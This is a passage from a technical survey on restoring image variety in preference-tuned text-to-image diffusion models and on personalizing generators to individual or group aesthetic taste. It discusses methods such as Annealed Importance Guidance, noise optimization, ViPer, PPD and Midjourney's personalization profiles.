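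## Recovering variety when images are sampled

Some methods can make a tuned generator's images more varied without further training. If the base model's weights are available, they can be blended with the tuned generator's weights. Other methods need only the tuned generator, and alter its prompt signal, initial noise or internal activations.

### Scaling down the tuning update

When tuning trains only LoRA weights, a user can shrink them before adding them to the base model's weights:

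new weights = base weights + a × LoRA weights

Setting a = 1 gives the tuned model, a = 0 gives the base model, and values in between give a mixture of the two. One training run therefore covers every strength of tuning, whereas a KL penalty requires a separate run for each strength.

Jena and colleagues show that scaling the update approximates a penalty on changes to the weights. If the penalty has strength α relative to the training objective, the best weights have a = 1/(1 + α), so halving the update corresponds to α = 1. The proof treats the objective as a simple bowl-shaped function around the tuned weights, which may be a poor approximation when tuning has changed the images a lot.

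Scaling also weakens the update equally at every denoising step, so a user who wants the base model's variety of poses has to give up some of the tuned model's visual polish.

### Annealed Importance Guidance

Annealed Importance Guidance (AIG), which Jena and colleagues introduced, avoids this by changing the mixture during sampling. At each step, both models estimate the noise in the current image, and the sampler uses

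ε = γ(t) · ε_base + (1 − γ(t)) · ε_tuned

The base model's weight, γ, starts at 1 and falls to 0 by the last step, so the composition comes from the base model and the finish from the tuned model. The user can change how quickly γ falls without retraining. The main drawback is having to run both models at each step where both have some weight.

The experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL, each tuned with DRaFT on PickScore or HPSv2. The researchers varied the strength of AIG, weight scaling and a KL penalty, then plotted the score against FID, recall and spectral distance from the base model. With PickScore, AIG had the best trade-off on both generators. Weight scaling came close on FID but had lower recall and a larger spectral distance, especially on SDXL. With HPSv2, AIG's lead was smaller.

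These measures favor AIG somewhat, because they give higher scores for similarity to the base model and AIG uses the base model to start every image. The KL penalty was also a weak baseline, since its gradient passed only through the last sampling step.

In a user study, 36 people cast more than 1,500 votes. Each vote compared nine images from the tuned model with nine made using AIG, and participants could call the two sets equal. They preferred AIG for both variety and quality, with no loss in how well the images matched the prompts. Counting every participant equally barely changed the results. But the study didn't include weight scaling, so it doesn't show that people would notice AIG's advantage over that simpler method.

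AIG restores the base model's variety of compositions but keeps the tuned model's visual style. The tuned models made cartoonish pictures even when the prompt specified a photo, and on such prompts AIG matched the text slightly less well than weight scaling, though it did better on most others. AIG also assumes that every composition from the base model has a high-scoring version nearby. This is reasonable for a change of style, but if the base model starts to draw two cats when the prompt specifies three, the tuned model's late steps are unlikely to add the third.

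Liu, Li and colleagues criticize AIG as a hand-tuned heuristic that does not prevent diversity from collapsing during training. The second point matters more to a developer who is about to tune a model than to someone who already has both the base and tuned models.

### Disturbing the prompt

CADS, short for condition-annealed diffusion sampling, doesn't need a base model. It adds random noise to the prompt's embedding in the early steps, when the composition forms, and removes the noise later so that the image can still follow the prompt. DRIFT adds similar noise to the prompt, but during training.

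In the DRIFT comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.5, CADS raised the base model's DreamSim diversity from 0.748 to 0.781, but the images scored lower than those generated without it. Because the base model was untuned, this test doesn't show whether CADS can restore diversity lost to preference tuning.

In later tests, CADS weakened prompt-following by very different amounts. In *It's Never Too Late*, Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026) ran it on FLUX.1 [schnell], a fast, few-step generator. DreamSim diversity rose from 0.307 to 0.363, while the CLIP score for prompt matching slipped from 0.332 to 0.323. In *Don't Settle at the Mode!*, Bhat, Parihar and colleagues (2026) got far more variety from FLUX.1-dev, but the CLIP score fell from 32.4 to 18.1 (on a scale 100 times larger), and the pictures had little to do with the prompts. On the four-step FLUX.2 [klein], CADS ruined prompt-following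 and also lowered DreamSim diversity, from 0.19 to 0.09.

Both teams were testing a competitor to their own method, and the amount of prompt noise probably explains much of the difference. A user would have to find a safe noise level for each generator.

### Choosing the initial noise

The same generator can give more varied images if the user picks the starting noise carefully. Group Inference, a 2025 method by Parmar and colleagues, starts generating many candidate images, drops the less promising ones partway through, and keeps a few that match the prompt and differ from one another.

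Harrington and colleagues adjust the noise instead of searching through random draws. They generate four images, measure their variety and quality, and calculate how small changes in the four noise arrays would affect both. They then change the arrays and repeat. A penalty keeps each array's overall size typical of random noise.

The choice of variety measure affects the result. Three identical images plus one completely different one have an average pairwise distance of 0.5, and so do four images that all differ from each other by 0.5. The first set has a Vendi score of 1.75, and the second has a score of about 2.9. A generator can raise the average distance by making a single odd image, but raising the Vendi score to 2.9 requires the whole set to spread out. People in the study preferred sets optimized with the Vendi score, or with a related determinant-based measure, to sets optimized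 for average distance.

With the determinant measure and HPSv2 as the quality score, DreamSim diversity on SDXL-Turbo rose from 0.262 to 0.457, and HPSv2 rose slightly. The Vendi score rose from 2.0 to its maximum of 4.0, which would mean that the four images were completely different. Four pictures of one subject never are, so the optimization probably exploited the DINOv2 features that the score uses. The rise in DreamSim diversity is better evidence of added variety. On FLUX.1 [schnell], diversity rose from 0.307 to 0.446 and HPSv2 fell from 0.304 to 0.293.

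In a separate test with 80 simple prompts, people also judged the optimized SDXL-Turbo set more varied than an ordinary one in 89% of comparisons.

Each round takes about 0.35 seconds on SDXL-Turbo and 1.1 seconds on FLUX.1 [schnell]. The runs behind these results were capped at 150 rounds (about 52 seconds) and 80 rounds (about 87 seconds), respectively. A smaller gain takes much less time. On SDXL-Turbo, six rounds, or about two seconds, produced more variety than Group Inference reached in 11 seconds.

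Other objectives failed in different ways. Optimizing DreamSim sometimes blurred an image, and optimizing color differences produced plain backgrounds. Optimizing LPIPS did not add a surfboard that was missing from the first image.

Most of the useful changes were in the noise's low frequencies, which form broad patches rather than fine grain. This suggested a shortcut of starting with "pink" noise, which has slightly stronger low frequencies. Without optimization, pink noise raised DreamSim diversity from 0.307 to 0.362 on FLUX.1 [schnell], about as much as CADS did, while HPSv2 fell from 0.304 to 0.297. Stronger versions left patchy artifacts.

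### Pushing internal features apart

Bhat and colleagues found that images for one prompt look alike when their network activations are alike. Their method, feature self-guidance, generates a batch of images together and pushes their activations apart during early sampling steps. On FLUX.1-dev, it does this in the second of 57 processing blocks, with 30 small updates at each of these steps.

Pushing too hard could produce activations that the rest of the network can't use. The method therefore runs the altered activations h̃ through the same block again to get a corrected version ĥ, and passes on the mixture

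h′ = β · ĥ + (1 − β) · h̃

A larger β makes images follow the prompt more closely but makes them less varied. The tests below used β = 0.4 and eight images per prompt.

| Sampling method on FLUX.1-dev | DreamSim diversity | Vendi score | CLIP score | PickScore | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 0.27 | 2.77 | 32.4 | 23.4 | 1.59 s |
| CADS | 0.69 | 7.31 | 18.1 | 18.3 | 1.59 s |
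| Group Inference, 8 of 64 | 0.35 | 3.37 | 32.5 | 23.3 | 2.86 s |
| Group Inference, 8 of 128 | 0.37 | 3.61 | 32.4 | 23.3 | 4.55 s |
| Feature self-guidance | 0.40 | 3.57 | 32.1 | 22.9 | 1.70 s |

Feature self-guidance gave about as much variety as Group Inference and took only 7% longer than ordinary sampling, because its updates never pass back through the whole network. Group Inference kept slightly better quality and followed prompts slightly better, so someone who needs a few good candidates might accept the longer wait.

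The method raised DreamSim diversity from 0.19 to 0.26 on FLUX.2 [klein], but only from 0.37 to 0.38 on Qwen-Image, whose images were already more varied. It also needs a batch, so it can't help a user who requests one image at a time.

### Varying the prompt

Users of a closed product usually can't change its noise or activations, but they can change the prompt. The simplest approach is to write a different prompt for each image, for example by varying the pose, viewpoint, setting, lighting or medium. A language model can write these prompts.

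Adding detail to a single prompt doesn't have the same effect. When Harrington and colleagues tested FLUX.1 [schnell] on detailed prompts averaging 67 words, ordinary sampling gave a DreamSim diversity of only 0.197, compared with 0.307 on a set of mostly short prompts. This is unsurprising, since all the images must share each added detail.

Varying the prompt adds only the differences that someone thought to write down, and Harrington and colleagues point out that some visual variation is hard to put into words. A strongly tuned generator may also respond weakly to prompt changes, as FLUX.1-dev did to Chen and colleagues' style prompts after Flow-GRPO tuning.

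### Raising the score without tuning

A developer can also raise the preference score during sampling, without changing the generator. The simplest way is to generate many images and keep the highest-scoring ones. ReNO and its successors instead increase each image's score by adjusting the noise it is generated from.

*Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation* (Hwang and Sung, 2026) addresses a common failure of this approach, in which the noise stops resembling random noise and the image becomes unrealistic. The method splits each update into frequencies and rescales it so that no frequency dominates, and it applies the same correction to the noise itself. On FLUX.1 [schnell], 200 rounds raised the LAION score from 5.99 to 8.91 without lowering PickScore. This took 232 seconds, extra time that a tuned model does not need.

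The Vendi score was higher after optimization (6.97) than for unoptimized images from the same noise (6.42) or images from fresh noise (6.61). But the calculation pooled 1,125 images, which would be 25 for each of the 45 animal names commonly used in such tests, so the score could be high even if the images for each prompt were repetitive.

*Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (Kim, Kim and Ye, 2026) measured variety among images from the same prompt. Its method, LeNO, trains a network to correct the noise in one pass instead of over hundreds of rounds. During training, LeNO applies 32 slightly different corrections to each noise array, scores the resulting images and uses GRPO to favor the corrections that produced better images. A penalty on the size of the corrections limits how far the noise, and therefore the images, can move from their original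 distribution.

On SDXL-Turbo, LeNO trained on the LAION predictor kept 99.2% of LPIPS diversity and 99.7% of the diversity in DINOv2 features, but the LAION score rose only from 5.34 to 5.46. In Yan and colleagues' test on another generator, even DDPO lost just 7% of its LPIPS diversity for a larger gain. LeNO's result therefore shows that a small gain is possible with almost no loss of variety, but it does not show how much variety would remain at a high score.

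Optimizing noise may protect variety somewhat, because each image can improve toward a high-scoring picture near its own starting point. But a search with unlimited time and no restraint could lead every noise array to the same top-scoring image.

### Why faces can still converge

These results are compatible with Abdel Magid and colleagues' finding that optimizing noise for HPS turned 89.2% of non-White people White, because general measures of variety capture little about who appears in an image. LPIPS averages differences over the whole picture, so a face that fills 5% of the image accounts for only about 5% of the result. Animal prompts can't reveal a change in people's apparent race.

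The experiments also used different scorers and optimization strengths. LeNO makes one limited correction, whereas the ReNO test ran for 100 rounds from specially chosen noise. A direct test would measure both DreamSim diversity and the mix of apparent races in the same optimized portraits.

### Hidden variety and lost variety

A narrowed generator may still be able to make other kinds of images but rarely do so from ordinary noise, or it may have lost the ability. Noise optimization and feature self-guidance leave the weights unchanged, so any realistic variety they uncover was still available. But researchers tested these methods mostly on distilled generators and didn't compare versions from before and after preference tuning, so the results don't show how much of the variety lost in tuning is recoverable. AIG and weight scaling can't show whether the tuned model retained that variety,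 because both bring back the base model's weights.

A user's chance of recovering a look also depends on how rare it has become. In the earlier example with β = 0.01, studio portraits made up 1% of images, so 64 random candidates would include at least one about 47% of the time. Snapshots appeared once in 8,900 images, so the chance of finding one would be 0.7%.

Three experiments could help separate the two cases. In the first, researchers would take compositions that the base model produces and the tuned model doesn't, then search for noise that makes the tuned model produce each one. Running the same search on the base model would show how often the search misses a composition that a model can produce. Finding such noise for the tuned model would prove that it can still produce the composition, but not finding any would be weaker evidence that it can't.

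Another test would be to add noise to the base model's images and have the tuned model denoise them. If the tuned model kept a half-noised side view of an elephant as a side view, its later steps could still produce that composition, and the loss of variety would come from the early steps. If it turned the elephant to face the camera, the later steps would have changed too.

Researchers could also compare how well the two models predict the noise added to images of each look. If the tuned model's error had risen sharply on snapshots but hardly at all on glossy illustrations, that would suggest its weights had lost some of their ability to make snapshots. A better choice of noise might then not be enough to bring snapshots back.

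## Models of individual and group taste in place of one aesthetic

Tuning on pooled choices can nearly eliminate a look that many people prefer, even if the scorer makes no mistakes. Suppose 60% of raters prefer look A, 40% prefer look B, and the base model makes both equally often. On the usual log-odds scale, an accurate scorer rates A higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best tuned model multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.405/β). At β = 0.1 the factor is about 58, so the model makes A 98% of the time. At β = 1 the factor is 1.5, so the model makes A 60% of the time.

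The table shows how this affects users who share the raters' tastes. The last row is for a hypothetical perfect personal model, which always gives each user the look they prefer.

| | Effective looks, all users together | Effective looks, one user | Users whose single image has their preferred look | Users who get it at least once in four images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.00 | 2.00 | 50% | 94% |
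| One tuned model, β = 0.1 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 60% | 63% |
| One tuned model, β = 1 | 1.96 | 1.96 | 52% | 93% |
| A perfect model for each user | 1.96 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |

If people see only one image, following the majority satisfies more of them than matching the 60/40 split does. With four images to choose from, matching the split is far better. The writer gwern similarly argues for training a generator to make the best image in a batch as good as possible, instead of raising the average. This goal is harder to train for because picking the best image has no simple gradient.

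Setting β = 1 matches the raters only because the base model was evenly split. If the base model had made A 90% of the time, the tuned model would make A 93% of the time. A distributional objective would avoid this by setting the target shares directly. Most of the research, though, is on learning what each person likes, which would bring results closer to the last row of the table.

### Predicting one person's choices

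In *Personalize at Test Time*, a user's score for an image is a weighted sum of its scores on 50 visual qualities, and only the weights differ between users. Suppose there were just two qualities, texture and color, and a grainy photograph scored 0.8 and 0.2 on them while a glossy illustration scored 0.2 and 0.9. A user who gives both qualities a weight of 1 would prefer the illustration, 1.1 to 1.0, while one who doubles the weight on texture would prefer the photograph, 1.8 to 1.3.

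To find the 50 qualities, the researchers had a vision-language model label 50,000 images for about 512 attributes, such as mood and art style, then used a neural network to compress the labels. They then fitted each user's weights to that user's recorded choices in Pick-a-Pic. The weights are a shared average plus a personal deviation, and a penalty keeps the deviation small unless the user's choices support a larger one.

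On 50 held-out choices from each of 631 users, the personal scorer was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 69.5% for a version with the same weights for everyone. This is a fairly clean comparison, but most of these users had made more than 110 choices. Pick-a-Pic also has about 14 pairs per prompt, so a user's choices for the same prompt may be in both the training and test data, which would make the test choices easier to predict.

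*Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe et al., 2026) introduces PAMELA, a new dataset of about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 images from FLUX.2 and Nano Banana. About 15 people rated each image, so the data show where they disagree. The PAMELA scorer takes the image, its prompt, the user's demographic details, and a learned representation of the user. For a new user, it uses 15 ratings to find the existing users with the most similar taste, then blends their representations.

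For new users, the scorer predicted which of two images a person had rated higher 66.3% of the time, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3. Some of this small gain may come from training on the same kinds of images as the test. On pairs where raters disagreed, which were harder to predict, the scorer was right 61.4% of the time for users it had trained on and 55.2% for new ones, compared with 50% for guessing. So after 15 ratings, it still captures rather little of what sets a new user apart. Noise in the ratings accounts for some of the errors, since overall accuracy rose to nearly 80% when the researchers ignored pairs that a user had rated almost equally.

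### Generators that take a user's taste as input

The most convincing test of personal images on people comes from Salehi, Shafiei and colleagues (2024), in *ViPer*. Users comment freely on a few images, and a vision-language model turns the comments into lists of liked and disliked attributes, such as "gloomy" or "vibrant colors". ViPer then changes the prompt's embedding to

E(prompt) + s · (E(liked) − E(disliked))

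where E is the generator's text encoder and the user sets the strength s with a slider. It applies the same difference during guidance, and it doesn't change the generator's weights.

Twenty people commented on 8 to 20 images each, then ranked sets of eight images made from the same prompt. When one image was personalized for the participant and the other seven came from ordinary SDXL, participants ranked their own first 86.1% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. One styled image stands out among seven plain ones, which is an obvious weakness of this test. In the second test, the other seven images were personalized for other people, and participants still ranked their own first 65.4% of the time. General attractiveness can't explain this second result, though participants might have recognized qualities they had just asked for, and the researchers made some effort to avoid people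 with similar tastes.

Writing comments takes effort, so other methods learn from choices alone. In *Personalized Preference Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models*, Dang, Singh and colleagues (2025) gave a vision-language model four of a user's past choices and used its internal representation of them as an extra input to the generator. They used the Diffusion-DPO loss to train the layers that process this input. In theory, the best model for each user is the usual optimum under a KL penalty, with a personal score in place of the pooled one. Their method, PPD, therefore avoids averaging people's tastes, but it still narrows each user's images as the penalty's weight, β, falls.

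GPT-4o judged which image each user would prefer, after seeing four of that user's choices. PPD beat the untuned generator, Stable Cascade, in 83% of comparisons for users in the training data and 78% for new users. The abstract of the preprint by Dang and colleagues gives an average of 76%. These win rates probably overstate the benefit of personalization, because ordinary preference tuning also beats an untuned generator. A better control would give PPD another user's choices, as the second ViPer test effectively did.

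*Personalize at Test Time* partly addresses this problem. It adjusts the initial noise of Stable Diffusion 3.5 to raise the personal score, and its images won 63.0% of comparisons with ordinary ones, while the researchers' own reproduction of PPD won 58.5%. Scores from PickScore, HPS and the LAION predictor hardly changed, which suggests the gain came from a better match to the user rather than general polish. But the judge was GPT-5.5, using a profile it had written from the user's past choices, so the result depends on how well that profile captures the user's taste.

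In *PIPE*, Ryu, Hsu and colleagues describe each user as a mixture of a fixed number of basic user types. They report win rates of 66.2% against SDXL and 63.2% against PPD.

A personalized generator can also collapse onto the average taste. In *Premier*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that with ordinary training their model learned only generic preferences and produced similar images for different users. They added a loss that pushes the adjustments for different users apart. An automatic measure of fit to the user's taste was 0.395 for the original generator, 0.450 for the personalized model without this loss, and 0.689 with it, so the model without the loss made less than a fifth of the improvement. Because the loss pushes these adjustments apart whether or not users' tastes differ, it could exaggerate differences between people with similar tastes.

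### Separate controls

A generator can also offer a control for each of several preferences and let the user balance them. Dang and colleagues tested this with three artificial users, one choosing images by CLIP score, one by the LAION predictor and one by HPSv2. A single PPD model learned all three users' preferences. It achieved 70% of the CLIP gain of a model tuned only on CLIP, and 54% and 77% of the equivalent gains for the LAION predictor and HPSv2.

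The model was trained on only the three pure preferences, but it also responded to mixtures. Raising the weight on one preference raised the corresponding score and usually lowered the others. With these weights, a user can reduce the influence of the aesthetic score when a prompt calls for a rough sketch. But users can't express a taste that none of the scorers covers, and each scorer already averages many people's judgments.

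Guo and colleagues call for a simpler control that would let users set how strongly preference tuning affects their images. ViPer has a similar slider for personal taste.

### Taste by group

Modeling groups takes less data from each person than modeling individuals. Maerten and colleagues averaged their scorer's representations of all users in an age range, then had a language model rewrite prompts to raise the group's predicted score. The images for younger groups had more saturated colors. They conclude that scorers that reward saturation have learned the taste of the dominant raters, not of people in general. This is consistent with HPSv2 and HPSv3, whose raters were mostly young adults. But the evidence is sample images steered by the scorer, so it shows what the scorer has learned about age, not whether older people would prefer the results.

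Averaging within a group also repeats the original problem on a smaller scale. If 60% of people over 60 prefer watercolors and 40% prefer sharp photographs, a model strongly tuned for that group would give nearly all of them watercolors. Someone whose own choices favor photographs would then mostly see watercolors because of their age. Types learned from people's choices, as in PIPE, at least don't assume that people of the same age or gender share a taste.

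With a group-aware objective, a single model could serve different groups, for example by maximizing the satisfaction of whichever group is worst off. In the opening example, that would give looks A and B equal shares, because any other split would leave one side with its preferred look less than half the time. A distributional objective would instead give them 60% and 40%. Choosing between the two objectives is a decision about fairness that better prediction of people's choices wouldn't settle.

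### Midjourney's profiles

Midjourney has offered personalization to ordinary users since version 6. According to The Decoder's *Midjourney's new personalized image feature lets you generate images*, the company reasoned that prompts leave much unspecified and that its generator had filled the gaps with the combined preferences and biases of the Midjourney community.

In Midjourney's original personalization system, users saw two images at a time and picked the one they preferred. Adding "--p" to a prompt applies the resulting profile, and users can share profiles by exchanging short codes, according to Midjourney's *Personalization* page. The "stylize" setting, from 0 to 1,000 with a default of 100, controls the strength of the profile's effect. The page doesn't explain how users' choices alter the generator.

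At launch, Midjourney's personalization required at least 200 ratings or likes from a user, according to The Decoder. Midjourney later reduced this to 40 ratings. Its *Profiles and Moodboards* said that a profile should be fairly stable by 200 ratings, though 2,000 would still improve it. The same update let users keep several profiles and create moodboards, which are styles built from uploaded images. In a newer interface, described in Midjourney's *Personalization and Web Updates*, users pick images from a scrolling list instead of comparing pairs. Users initially had to set up a personalization profile before they could use Version 7, according to niji・journey's *How do I enable Personalization?*, a help page for Midjourney's anime generator.

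These pages show examples of the effect but don't measure it. The most detailed outside account is by gwern, who rated 5,445 image pairs in about a week during the version 6 period. The resulting profile helped counter Midjourney's default look, with its strong colors and single centered figures, but ratings beyond about the first 400 seemed to add very little.

A likely reason is that most of the pairs were uninformative. If a person chooses a Dutch abstract painting over a swimsuit photograph, the choice could reflect the subject, the medium, the colors or a flaw in one of the images. A choice that the system can predict with 95% confidence also provides less than 0.29 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for a choice that is equally likely to go either way. The system should therefore need far fewer ratings if it asks about similar images that differ in style, and about choices it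 can't yet predict.

After many ratings, gwern also had to make a deliberate effort not to keep choosing the glossy, well-made but unoriginal image, a problem that better questions wouldn't entirely solve. If tired raters drift this way, even personal profiles will move toward the common look. Still, *Midjourney Personalization Flaws*, a summary of gwern's comments, recommends the personalization feature.

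### More variety between users, less for each one

Personal tuning can make images more varied across a population while reducing the variety each person sees. In the opening table, replacing one strongly tuned model with personal models raises the effective number of looks across all users from 1.09 to 1.96, but lowers it for each user from 1.09 to 1.00.

The main tests in these studies measure how well images fit each user's taste, not how varied the images are across a population. To measure variety, researchers could generate several images per user from the same prompts, then compute a Vendi score for each user's images and one for all users' images combined. They would need both because the combined score could rise even if each user's images were very repetitive. They would also need both scores for the base model and for a model tuned on pooled choices.

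Such repetition may appear in Maerten and colleagues' work. When they ran their prompt rewriting twice for the same user, with different random choices by the language model, it produced similar elements both times. One user's prompt about plants against raw concrete walls became a mystical forest scene in both runs. They present this as evidence that the scorer reliably identifies the user's taste. It may well do so, but a user who asks for concrete walls and gets a misty forest has also lost some control over the image.

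Early choices could narrow a profile further. At launch, Midjourney counted likes as well as ratings, and a user who applies a profile mostly sees images it has already shaped. Liking those images would strengthen the profile. The random pairs that gwern complained about are inefficient, but they keep showing users images outside their profile. A system that had users rate only likely favorites could lose this protection.

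Guo and colleagues worry that people's tastes may gradually adapt to the generator. Someone who asks for blurry or sorrowful images and keeps getting glossy ones may come to regard gloss as good work. Polished images also fill social media, shape what audiences expect, and end up in the preference data for the next model. Guo and colleagues offer this as a warning, not a measured result. If they are right, personal models trained on people's choices would reflect tastes that earlier generators helped to form.

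Personalization can also hide bias. If a user tends to choose images of White doctors, a personal model can learn to draw only White doctors for that user, while everyone's images taken together might look balanced. Methods that describe new users through existing ones also risk giving a person with unusual taste a blend of other people's preferences. *Personalize at Test Time* acknowledges that personalized generation can reinforce biased preferences, and that a user's history and learned weights can reveal sensitive information. Privacy also limits research. Abdal (2026) used synthetic user profiles in *Visual Personalization Turing Test* because real data were inaccessible.

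### Deliberately opinionated models

Some developers think it is better to tune a model to one well-defined taste, chosen by the developer, than to an average taste. Krea, which blames averaging for much of the "AI look", tuned FLUX.1 Krea this way. The approach needs no data from individual users, and they can understand a product's style before they choose it. In the opening example, one company could make a model for look A and another a model for look B. Everyone who picked the right product would get the look they prefer, as they would with perfect personal models.

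Maerten and colleagues' user study offers some support for this view. Participants compared images from FLUX.2 after prompt rewriting for their own taste, for another participant's taste or for a general scorer. On an Elo scale, where a higher score means more wins, the results were:

| Prompt rewriting aimed at | Score |
|---|---|
| The participant's own taste | 1065 |
| Another participant's taste | 1038 |
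| None (original prompt) | 1016 |
| HPSv3 | 959 |
| Q-Align, a general quality scorer | 922 |

Images made for someone else's taste beat those made for either general scorer. By the usual Elo formula, images made for a participant's own taste would beat those made for someone else's only about 54 times in 100. So a model with a definite taste could please many people who don't exactly share it.

But the PAMELA scorer was also trained on images from newer generators than the general ones were, so its advantage could come from better data rather than from aiming at one person. The scorer can run without the user's details, and rewriting prompts for that version would be a good control. The study personalized images for only six people, using 18 prompts.

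Opinionated models keep a population's images varied only if there are several with different tastes and people spread out among them. The LAION predictor is a cautionary example. Its ratings came from many people, but one person chose its design and mix of training data largely by his own taste, and developers have since used it to filter data and tune many generators. Midjourney's shareable codes could spread one taste in the same way, on a smaller scale, if many users adopted the same profile.

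A model with one strong aesthetic is also a poor default for a general-purpose product, because people who dislike that aesthetic may not know alternatives exist. It makes more sense for an animation studio or magazine that wants a consistent style and can judge the results itself. A general-purpose product could instead let users switch between a few clearly different styles. This would need less personal data than individual profiles and make it easier for users to leave a style they had tired of.
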